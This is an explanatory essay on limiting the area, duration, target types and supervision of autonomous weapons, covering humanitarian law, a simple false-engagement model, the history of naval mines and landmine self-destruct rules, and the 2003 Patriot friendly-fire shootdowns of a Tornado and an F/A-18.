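# Limiting where and when autonomous systems may operate, and why the limits are hard to set

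## What it means to limit where and when an autonomous system operates

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task by responding to its surroundings, without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis and missile batteries that fire by themselves at incoming rockets. Because the machine's actions depend on its surroundings, the people responsible for it cannot predict exactly what it will do. They can narrow the possibilities by confining it to an area, a period, a type of task or a set of conditions. Armed forces set such limits on weapons, and regulators set them on drones and cars.

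How well a limit works depends on the operating context, meaning the place, time, people, objects and conditions around a system that affect what it does. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), distinguishes reliability from predictability. Reliability measures how often a system fails, and predictability measures how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A landmine whose fuse works every time is perfectly reliable but still unpredictable, because the soldier who laid it does not know who will step on it. Limits on task, place and time mainly make a system more predictable.

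Most of the argument about such limits concerns weapons. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against one target. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this definition the standard view, since the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and many scholars hold some version of it, but they object that it is broad enough to include landmines. Narrow definitions also have problems. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The broad definition is more useful for discussing where and when a weapon may operate, because users face the same problem with a mine as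 with an armed drone that searches for and attacks targets by itself.

*Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36, distinguishes between applying force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what". A gunner does the first, because a person has judged that the target is at a particular spot at that moment. An autonomous weapon does the second. Its makers give it a target profile, the set of conditions under which it will strike, and it strikes whatever meets them. For a common type of anti-personnel mine, the profile is a weight above roughly 10 kilograms. Other weapons use the heat-shape of a vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile. The profile only approximates what the user intends to strike, and a child or a large dog can also weigh more than 10 kilograms. Anything wrongly classed as a target is called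 a false positive. Limits on the area and duration of the weapon's operation give the user back a little control over where and when it applies force.

### Kinds of limit

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sorts the available measures into controls on the weapon's settings, controls on the environment, and controls through a human supervisor. It also notes that designers can program a limit on space or time into a weapon, or users can impose one directly; most limits come in both forms.

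| What is limited | Built into the machine | Ordered by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A fixed mount, a short range, or a geofence (a boundary stored in software that a machine must stay inside or outside) | Launch only inside a named zone |
| Duration | A self-destruct timer, or a battery that runs flat | Switch off at a set hour |
| Target type | The target profile | Use only against radars |
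| Number of engagements | A single warhead, or a counter in software | Load a set number of rounds |
| Presence of civilians | Sensors that look for protected objects | Choose an empty site, fence it, warn people away |
| Weather and light | A check that aborts the mission in fog | Do not launch at night |
| Human supervision | A radio link and an abort control | Keep a trained person watching throughout |

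A built-in limit keeps working when the radio fails or the operator forgets, but an engineer chose it long before the mission and had to imagine the conditions. A commander's order can fit the latest intelligence, but it holds only while people obey it and can still reach the machine. Many limits combine the two. The manufacturer supplies a boundary function and the user enters the coordinates, so either can make a mistake.

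The presence of civilians is the hardest of these to build into a system. Diplomats and engineers have sometimes suggested a weapon that holds its fire when it recognises an ambulance. Moyes objects that such a feature protects only what a sensor can recognise, whereas the law presumes that objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. Moyes also points out that many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and that some are marked more visibly than others. Armed forces have mostly relied on choosing or controlling the weapon's surroundings instead. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper reissued in 2026, they use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. They fix many of these weapons in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Landmines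 are a long-standing and harmful exception to these practices.

Supervision sounds like the limit that could replace all the others, but it is expensive and people are poor at it. A supervisor needs to understand the situation, to have enough time to act and to have some means of acting. Attention drifts, and it drifts further the more reliable the machine appears. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose work Boulanin and colleagues report, proposed a rule for the number of people required:

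N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

Here N_v is the number of vehicles, N_p is the number of payloads on them, and the extra person is a safety officer. One armed drone with one payload therefore needs three people. But *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives these reasons why armed forces want autonomy: the radio link may fail or the enemy may jam it, events may move too fast for a remote operator, or there may be too many machines for the people available. In each of these cases supervision will also be weak, so control has to come mostly from limits on area, duration and targets.

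### The legal reason for limits

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties relevant to these limits. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means that spare civilians, and cancelling or suspending an attack that turns out to be unlawful. These duties bind people, who must apply them to each attack in the circumstances at the time.

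Area and duration matter because of the words "a particular attack". Moyes set out the argument in a paper for Article 36 (2016), written for the talks on autonomous weapons that states hold in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. An attack may involve several strikes on several objects, Moyes wrote, but it must have some boundary in space and time, or the commander has nothing definite to judge. If a weapon can search a wide area for a long time, its users are tempted to call the whole mission one attack, so that a single approval at the start covers a string of strikes that no person has considered. If the habit spread, people would move from judging the legality of each local action towards judging the campaign as a whole, and an operation might look acceptable on balance even though individual acts within it broke the law.

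Moyes gives the example of a group of fighting vehicles. If they are together in a bounded area that the commander knows, it may be reasonable to let a weapon attack them one by one. But if the same vehicles are spread over a larger and larger area that the commander knows less and less about, at some point the commander's judgement is no longer about anything specific. Moyes adds that, in environments of equal complexity, more area and more time always mean less control. He also acknowledges that a large patch of sea may be easier to understand than a small patch of land. The principle therefore helps in comparing an area with a larger version of the same area, but is much less useful for choosing between different environments, such as a bay and a street.

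The ICRC's position paper draws the practical consequence. Since the user will not know what triggers a strike, or when, the user must judge at the moment of activation that every possible strike would be lawful, across the entire area and for the whole period. Consider what this demands under each duty:

- **Distinction.** A tank is a military objective by its nature and will still be one in an hour. A civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers is a military objective only while it does so. A weapon sent to hunt that kind of truck may find a similar one full of people fleeing.
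- **Proportionality.** Both sides of the comparison move. People come and go near the target, and the advantage of destroying it changes too: knocking out a radar is worth more when it clears the way for an air raid than when the raid is over.
- **Precautions.** The duty to call off an attack presupposes that somebody can see what is happening and has the means to stop it.

There is a dispute about when an attack with such a weapon begins. Boulanin and colleagues argue in their 2020 study that it begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the profile is in danger, even before the sensors detect it. The United States told the Geneva talks in 2019 that merely activating a weapon "might not constitute an 'attack' at all". The ICRC answers that people must make the legal assessments, and that after activation the weapon strikes without further human action. An attack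 that began only when the machine picked a target would therefore begin after the last human decision.

On the SIPRI–ICRC account, control over the environment lets a commander make judgements in advance. A commander who launches a system into an area without civilians can reasonably rely on the planning assumptions as long as civilians stay out. Where targets are among civilians and conditions change quickly, those assumptions are not enough, and the commander has to compensate by setting tighter limits on space and time and supervising the system live.

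No general rule of humanitarian law fixes a maximum area or duration for autonomous weapons, and Moyes concedes that the law alone does not set the boundary. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, found that states had yet to say clearly how far a weapon may travel as part of one attack or how long beforehand the legal judgement may be made. They traced this to a deeper disagreement about what the law requires. Some governments and experts read it as a set of rules about effects, so that any combination of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. Others think that it also requires human judgement, even when the results would be lawful without it. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, takes a position between these, arguing that relying on the weapon may satisfy the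 legal duties in some circumstances, while other circumstances require a good deal of direct human involvement.

The reply is correct about the text of the law, but it proves less than it seems to. On either reading, users must be able to foresee what the weapon will do, and experts from both camps, consulted by SIPRI and the ICRC in 2019, agreed that users need some control over the weapon's settings, surroundings and supervision. The camps disagree about a future weapon accurate enough for users to trust across a whole province. For existing weapons, the permissible area and time depend on what the commander knows about the place. The ICRC wants a treaty that sets legal limits on both.

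### A simple model of false engagements

A rough formula shows how area, time and surroundings combine:

E = pA(d + rT)

E is the expected number of false engagements in one mission, A is the area in square kilometres and T is the duration in hours. Lookalikes are harmless objects that resemble the target. There are d of them per square kilometre at the start, and r more arrive per square kilometre per hour. The weapon has a probability p of mistaking any one of them for a target. The area therefore holds Ad lookalikes at launch, another ArT arrive during the mission, and the weapon misclassifies a fraction p of the total. The formula assumes that the weapon examines each object once, that it strikes whatever it misclassifies and that nobody intervenes.

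Article 36 (2015) named the same quantities at an earlier Geneva meeting. The organisation said that a user has less control if the weapon operates for longer, ranges more widely, relies on broader indicators, or works among more people and objects that match those indicators.

The following cases use invented inputs, purely for illustration, with p set at 0.01 throughout.

| Case | A (km²) | T (hours) | d | r | E |
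|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small box, open country | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Large box, open country | 100 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Small box, town | 4 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 4 |

In the small country box, the weapon makes one false engagement in about 25 missions. Making the area 25 times larger and the duration 12 times longer multiplies the expected number by more than 160, because the number of objects that arrive during the mission depends on area multiplied by time. It also raises the share of false engagements that involve these later arrivals. Of the 6.5 false engagements expected in the large box, 0.5 involve objects that were there at launch and 6 involve objects that arrived later, so even perfect photographs taken before launch would show a commander less than a tenth of the problem.

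The town mission has the same limits on area and time as the first case, but the expected number of false engagements is a hundred times higher. Anyone who read only the order, "four square kilometres, thirty minutes", could not tell the two missions apart. Even if the mission lasted no time at all, the 200 lookalikes already in the town would produce an expected 2 false engagements. To match the risk of the small country area over the same half hour, the commander would have to shrink the town area to 0.04 square kilometres, a square 200 metres on a side. Limits of place and time therefore protect people only if somebody knows what is inside the area. Moyes likewise argues that such limits do not by themselves ensure adequate information, which people still have to gather.

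A cap on the number of engagements, by contrast, requires no knowledge of the surroundings. A weapon that can strike once can make at most one false engagement, whatever the true values of p, d and r. A cap helps most when mistakes come in clumps. If the software mistakes one farm tractor for a missile launcher, it will probably make the same error with the next, so many missions pass without incident and a few produce many false engagements. The average E doesn't show how bad those few missions are, but a cap limits the number of false engagements in each.

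However, the cap does not make the weapon more accurate. Suppose that the town also contains one real target, that the weapon always recognises it, that the mistakes are independent and that the weapon meets everything in random order. With an average of 4 false positives, it will fire its single shot at a lookalike about three times in four. The cap also has to apply to the whole operation, not just to each weapon, because a commander can launch twenty single-shot drones. Even then, it does not limit the casualties from each strike. A large warhead that scatters fragments over a street does far more harm than a bullet, so Moyes would have commanders control the scale of force as well as the number of times a weapon may apply it.

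### Why the limits are hard to set

The formula needs four or five numbers, and people seldom have good values for any except A and T. One reason is that operating contexts vary too much to list. Van Diggelen and colleagues name some of the factors that make up a military context, including enemy tactics, the presence of civilians, the degree of uncertainty, and whether the operation is offensive or defensive. They stress that a small change in context can reverse the moral assessment. They retell a case from a US colonel who served in Afghanistan, in which Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building and the soldiers do not know whether there are families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, go in after the fighters, or withdraw. Restricting an operation to that one building would be about as tight as a geographical limit can get, but the choice would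 be just as hard. In July 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute published a compendium of scenarios for examining autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law. *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026) presents the compendium as a reference tool for states. Worked scenarios help people reason about new situations, but no collection of them will be complete.

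Engineers deal with the variety by specifying an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they intend a system to work. A delivery drone's domain might be daylight, no rain, wind below 10 metres per second, and a location within 5 kilometres of the depot. Civilian industries have standards for such constraints. But the people who define a domain may leave out conditions that matter, and the domain protects people only if the machine or its operator can tell when conditions have moved outside it.

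Even within the listed conditions, a system may face distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which people use it. Suppose that a weapon recognises vehicles by engine heat and that its makers tested it only on armoured vehicles. Moyes argues that it would be wrong to tell a commander on that basis that the weapon targets only armoured vehicles, since nobody has checked what else gives off the same heat. In the formula, distribution shift is an error in p. If the true chance of a mistake in the snow is 0.05 rather than the 0.01 that the makers measured in summer, the expected number of false engagements in the small country box rises from 0.04 to 0.2, with no change to the area, the time or the traffic. This error is harder to catch when a system has learned from examples, because the features that trigger a false positive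 may be unlike anything a person would notice.

Boulanin and colleagues say that hours, days, weeks or even months can pass between launch and strike. In that time, civilians may move close to a target, soldiers may leave a house so that it is no longer a military objective, or the commander's aim may change. Enemies also adapt deliberately, using decoys and false signals, which is why the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than peacetime experience would suggest. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a resulting trade-off. People who exercise control beforehand have time to think, but the earlier they do so, the less accurate their information about the context is. People who exercise control in real time have that information but may not have enough time to act on it. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend deciding as much as possible in advance and keeping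 a way to make late corrections, which is sensible where the radio link still works.

The last difficulty is that nobody setting a limit can be sure how people will use the autonomy. Lawyers review a new weapon against its normal or expected use, and in 2015 the organisation Article 36 asked how a review could ensure that a weapon intended only for defence would stay in that role. The degree of autonomy in use can be equally unclear. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that a person made when launching it. People decide less in advance when they lay a naval mine set to explode at a particular ship's sound, and less still when they deploy an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classes as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues find no clear line between the three. Use also changes over time, and the ICRC reports that armed forces are using autonomous weapons against more types of target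 and in more situations.

Improvements in the technology can add to that movement. Moyes warns that a feature meant to protect civilians may persuade commanders to use force in places they know less about, and so lead to more attacks. For example, if a better sensor halves p and its owners respond by tripling the area, the expected number of false engagements rises by half.

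## Naval mines and landmines that must switch themselves off

Mines are the oldest weapons that act without a person choosing the moment. They were also the first to come under legal limits on when and where they could operate, so there is more than a century of experience with how well such limits work.

The law on mines began with naval mines. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), the summary of a workshop of legal experts, dates their first extensive use to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Thousands of mines around the ports of eastern Russia caused heavy losses in both fleets and damaged merchant ships during and after the war. The dominant naval powers then wanted to ban mines, especially unanchored ones. Emerging naval powers objected because they wanted to keep using them to hamper pursuers and blockade ports.

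### An hour adrift

The compromise was *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). It covers contact mines, which explode when a hull strikes them, and torpedoes. Article 1 forbids drifting mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. A moored mine, which floats on a cable tied to an anchor, must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed.

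According to Chatham House, the one-hour limit was meant to give a warship time to drop mines behind it and escape, and to make the water safe again for merchant ships soon afterwards. Limiting how long a drifting weapon stays live also limits the area it can threaten. In a hypothetical current of two knots, a mine would drift at most two nautical miles in an hour, so it would stay within a circle of about 13 square nautical miles. If it stayed live for a day, the circle would be 576 times as large.

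A moored mine is meant to disarm itself when it breaks loose from its mooring. The pull of the cable can hold an electrical switch closed, so that if the cable snaps, the switch opens and breaks the firing circuit without anyone having to act.

The Convention's exceptions were broad. It set no deadline for disarming a moored mine that stayed on its cable. States at war promised only to "do their utmost" to make such mines harmless "within a limited time", and to announce the danger zones once they stopped watching them, as soon as military needs allowed. Article 2 banned mining the enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a state could avoid the ban by having a second purpose. States that did not yet own mines of the required pattern had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no fixed date. Under Article 7, the Convention applied only if every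 state fighting in the war was a party. Plotnikov (2025) points out in *International Law on Naval Mines* that the Russian Empire never joined. Russia fought in the First World War from the beginning, so on a strict reading the Convention bound no state in that war, and it has not strictly applied in any war since.

Governments still appealed to the Convention. In September 1914, according to the newspaper report *Mines and Humanity*, Lord Wimborne told the House of Lords that mines lay in great quantities on North Sea trade routes, and that the British government regarded this as out of harmony with the spirit of the Convention. Germany had laid the first field on the day the war started, and the cruiser HMS *Amphion* sank on it the next day. But Britain's own mines also moved from where they were laid. According to a U.S. Naval Institute account of the British mining campaign, those in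 the English Channel dragged several miles within a few days, as their designers had fully expected. The Convention had no rule for this. A mine that drags its anchor along the seabed has not broken loose, so it may lawfully stay live even after it leaves the area where its owners think it is. Other British mines did break their mooring wires, and the drifting mines alerted the Germans to the minefields. The account concludes that the rule on loose mines was not realistic.

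The British also tried a timer, because they wanted to use the mined waters again themselves. They fitted some mines with a plug that was supposed to dissolve after 38 days and let the mine sink. The plugs proved unreliable, and the navy feared that it had lost at least one minelaying submarine, E34, to a mine that was still active in an old field.

The Convention mentions only contact mines, but in the Second World War Germany also laid magnetic mines, which explode when a steel hull passes near them. Levie (1972) judged in *Mine Warfare and International Law* that the mining campaigns of both world wars amply showed how insufficient the 1907 rules were.

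Lawyers disagree about how much of the Convention binds states that never joined. The Chatham House summary treats it as customary law, which binds all states. Plotnikov replies that Article 7 makes this hard to accept for the treaty itself, but that the treaty's rules express the duties of distinction and precaution, which do bind all states. The participants at Chatham House thought that a mine able to tell targets apart need not switch off when it breaks loose, since its owner should have programmed it to attack only lawful targets. This replaces a simple mechanical limit with trust in a target profile, and a loose mine may drift into waters where nobody has tested that profile.

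Loose mines became a hazard again in the Black Sea in 2022. An Estonian cargo ship, the *Helt*, sank near Odesa in March, allegedly after a drifting mine struck it, and in September an explosion damaged a Romanian minesweeper. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. Plotnikov finds it impossible to establish whether storms broke the mines loose or someone released them deliberately, and does not know whether they had any mechanism to make them harmless. Only people who can examine a mine before it goes into the water, or recover it afterwards, can check a limit built into it.

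### Fences and timers on land

On land, the main rules on timers are in *Amended Protocol II* (1996), which is part of the CCW. The United Nations treaty collection entry *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* lists 107 parties. The Protocol distinguishes self-destruction, in which an automatic mechanism destroys the mine, from self-deactivation, in which an essential part, such as a battery, runs out permanently. For anti-personnel mines, it combines these mechanisms with limits on where the mines may be laid.

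| Anti-personnel mine | Limit of place | Limit of time |
|---|---|---|
| Laid by hand, no timer | Inside a marked and fenced perimeter that soldiers monitor | Clear the mines before abandoning the area |
| Laid by hand outside such a perimeter | None of this kind | Self-destruction and self-deactivation |
| Above ground, throwing fragments in an arc of under 90 degrees | Right beside the unit that laid it, with soldiers keeping civilians out | 72 hours without the fence or the timer |
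| Fired by artillery or rocket, or dropped from an aircraft | Recorded area, with a warning to civilians unless circumstances prevent it | Self-destruction and self-deactivation, always |

Soldiers who lay mines by hand can either fence the minefield or use mines with timers. An army that scatters mines from a distance must use timers, because it cannot fence ground it does not hold. If enemy action forces an army out of a fenced area, or makes it impossible to comply, the army no longer has to mark, monitor or clear the minefield until it regains control.

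The Protocol is much looser about mines aimed at vehicles. It requires timers on remotely delivered ones only "to the extent feasible", and gives no figure for how reliable the timer must be. States tried to agree on stricter rules, but a document from the 2006 talks, held in the library of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists "active life", the time for which a mine stays dangerous, as one of the two most controversial issues.

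The Technical Annex allows no more than 10% of activated anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up mechanism, so that no more than one in a thousand still functions after 120 days.

In a typical electronic design, a clock starts when the mine arms itself and fires the charge when the time is up. If the clock fails, the battery eventually goes flat, and the fuse cannot fire without electricity. This back-up does not work for a purely mechanical fuse, where a footstep releases a spring, because that needs no battery. The Annex would allow as many as 99 of the 1,000 mines to lie in the ground on day 120, unable to function but still full of explosive, and a clearance team cannot tell from the surface which one is live.

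If 10% of the self-destruct mechanisms fail, the back-up must fail in no more than 1% of those mines:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

Multiplying the two failure rates is safe only if the back-up's 1% rate holds for mines whose clocks have failed. If hard landings tend to damage both mechanisms, the back-up might fail in 10% of the mines with broken clocks. Then 10 mines in 1,000 would stay live, ten times the permitted number, even though the back-up might rarely fail in tests on undamaged mines.

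Testing for such a low failure rate takes many mines. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one in a thousand still works, a laboratory would have to run about 3,000 mines for 120 days and find none working. If it can assume that the two mechanisms fail independently, it needs only about 30 successes in a row for the self-destruct mechanism and about 300 for the back-up. This saves money, but a hard landing would make the assumption invalid. Temperature also matters because it changes how fast a battery runs down.

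The Annex sets standards for how mines are designed and built, but mines in a muddy field may fail more often than those standards allow. Measuring the real failure rate requires counting the mines that armed themselves and the mines still live after the deadline. Clearance teams can count the live mines, but the number that armed themselves has to come from military records. If a team finds 20 live mines, the failure rate is 2% if 1,000 mines armed themselves and 0.2% if 10,000 did. The Protocol requires armies to record the number, type, date and self-destruction period of the mines they scatter, but its parties report only to one another on the technical requirements, and no outside inspector checks compliance.

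### Why the Mine Ban Treaty made no exception

Many governments and campaigners thought these rules far too weak. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, took the matter out of the CCW, where every state had to agree, and in October 1996 invited governments to come back in fourteen months and sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Its parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, including those with timers, and they may not attach reservations.

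The three objections to an exception were that civilians are in danger while the timer runs, that some timers fail, and that people lose track of where the mines are. A rough count of "mine-days" helps show how serious the first two are. One mine-day is one live mine in the ground for one day. The count below assumes that nobody clears the mines or steps on them, and that mines without timers keep working for ten years.

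| 1,000 mines over ten years | Days 0–30 | Days 30–120 | Day 120 to year ten | Total mine-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No timer | 30,000 | 90,000 | 3,530,000 | 3,650,000 |
| Timer at the Annex's limits | 30,000 | 9,000 | 3,530 | 42,530 |
| Same, but 50 mines still live after day 120 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 176,500 | 215,500 |

Timers that meet the standard remove nearly 99% of the mine-days, which is the best argument for them and a strong one. But about 70% of the remaining mine-days fall in the first 30 days, when every mechanism may be working as intended, so more reliable mechanisms would not protect a farmer who crosses the field in the second week. The total also depends heavily on the failure rate. If 5% of the mines outlive both mechanisms (bottom row), the total is five times higher, and most of it comes after day 120.

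Mine-days also understate the harm done by the few mines that fail to switch off. If a family knows that a field may contain one live mine, they cannot safely use any of it until someone has searched it all. Lost records make this worse, and scattered mines are hard to record well in the first place. Under the Protocol, armies must record the exact position of each hand-laid mine where feasible. For scattered mines, they may record an estimated area, usually by its corner points, and they have to mark the ground only when they can.

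Armed forces reply that mines slow an attacker and that a ban binds only the states that accept it. Russia, China and the United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted in Global Rift, says Russia's mass use of these mines since 2022 has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Military analysts cited in The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) thought leaving the treaty could help Ukraine slow Russian advances. Timers strengthen the military case for mines, because an army that expects to counter-attack does not want its own mines in the way, as the British found in the North Sea.

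It is unclear from the record since 1997 whether an exception would have been wise. Parties to the treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. But mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and at least 84% were civilians. These figures come from Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Because they cover many kinds of explosives, they show how much harm long-lived weapons do but not how much of it a timer would prevent.

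### The return to mines in Europe

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the Mine Ban Treaty, with Poland's withdrawal taking effect last, on 20 February 2026. The five governments cited the change in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine (UN News, 2025). Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. In Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*, Mark Hiznay of Landmine Monitor warned that clearing the land can take decades if the five states use mines, a warning that applies most clearly to mines without timers.

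All five remain parties to *Amended Protocol II*, so they are back under the 1996 rules and must either fence and monitor their minefields or use mines that expire. A border barrier has to last for years, and mines that expire after 30 days would need replacing every month, so the obvious choice is a marked and monitored field of long-lived mines. But an invasion may drive off the soldiers who monitor it. The escape clause would then apply, and the long-lived mines would remain behind a fence that nobody maintains. A government could guard against this by fitting the mines with batteries that last a year or two, which the Protocol permits but does not require for mines inside a fence.

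The alternative is to keep mines in storage and scatter them once an attack begins. Scattered mines must have timers that meet the Annex's requirements. UN News reported signs that Ukraine had used new mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently delivered by drone. A mine released from a drone appears to count as "dropped from an aircraft" under the Protocol. A defender who scatters mines this way can place a barrier where the enemy is, but has little time to warn anyone.

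People can check a timer in advance, which is a great advantage over most limits on weapons. The Protocol requires newer mines to carry a serial or lot number and a date of production, so an inspector can take samples from a lot, start the clocks and count how many mines still work on day 120. Drafts on autonomous weapons at the Geneva talks contain self-destruction clauses too. But whoever sets the clock has to guess who will be in the area for as long as it runs. Suppose an army scatters 30-day mines across a track that only enemy soldiers use. On the fifth day the front moves, and families from the next village flee along the track on foot. The timers are working correctly and have 25 days left. The commander still has a legal duty to take precautions, such as putting up signs, broadcasting a warning or clearing a path, but can do so only if soldiers can still reach the track and somebody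 notices the families.

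## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003

Air defence systems are the usual example of autonomous weapons that most people accept. A missile battery guards one place, so its crew can learn what is normal there. The crew can turn on automatic fire for short periods when they expect an attack. The intended targets are mostly missiles, which have nobody inside and arrive too fast for a person to aim at each one. The crew watches throughout and can stop the firing. Few other weapons combine human supervision with limits on area, time and target type.

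The Patriot, an American truck-mounted system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, largely fitted this description during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of these engagements were clear successes and the ninth was a probable one. But within two weeks the batteries also destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

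### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery's radar scans the sky, and a computer combines successive detections of an object into a track, a record of its position and movement. The computer compares the track with stored criteria to classify the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the battery itself.

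The battery also sends a coded radio signal, and a working transponder on a friendly aircraft replies. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF). It has several modes, including Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and Mode 4, which is encrypted.

The crew then adds information that the radar cannot supply, such as reports from other units and the rules of engagement. A switch sets the battery to semi-automatic mode, in which it cannot fire until an operator authorises it, or automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort the interceptor in flight.

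In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had little else to hit at that altitude, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted almost any risk of error. Patriot inherited Safeguard's logic but worked in lower, more crowded airspace. Early studies found that its rules handled unusual or ambiguous cases too poorly for use against aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

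That limit lasted until the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for an operator to manage each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. According to Hawley, the Army came home overconfident, kept relying on automatic mode, and reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned against this in a 1992 paper, and an investigator later said the paper had predicted everything that happened in Iraq in 2003.

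### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew on the ground was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on its display, indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. It had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The crew fired, and the interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

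The main account, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), summarises the RAF inquiry and lists the computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles among the causes of the accident. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many types of such missile available worldwide, and a jet descending towards an airfield met them. The inquiry board thought that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. In the false-engagement model, broad criteria raise the chance of a mistake, and there were many objects in the sky over Kuwait that could be mistaken for missiles.

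The identification signal should have revealed the mistake. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's was not, most likely because its power supply had failed. Some such failures produced no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it had responded to a signal at any point in the mission. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board thought this made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have responded in Mode 1 either.

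A transponder reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign. If one sortie in a hundred had a broken transponder, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would have been 410 friendly flights that did not reply, compared with nine enemy ballistic missiles.

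The crew had few other ways to check. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and it had no data link showing the wider air picture. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the crew would probably have recognised the Tornado as friendly with a better understanding of that picture. The Army had also trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had drilled them on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms.

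Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

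The Tornado's crew had followed the rules too, flying at the published speed and height for a return to base. The planners who wrote that procedure had not accounted for where the Patriot batteries were and which way they could fire. There was a separate procedure for aircraft with a failed transponder, but crews could use it only if they knew about the failure.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Within days, they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that a battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. A Patriot battery shot down a second friendly aircraft while this limit was in force.

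On 2 April a US Navy F/A-18C was on a bombing run near Karbala, south of Baghdad. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports the official finding that two Patriot batteries told a command centre they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile. Hawley says that there was no missile and that the track came from electromagnetic interference with the radar. If the same interference reached both radars, the second report did not make the first more credible.

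The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor, a newer type with its own seeker, searched for a ballistic missile, found none and homed in on the F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

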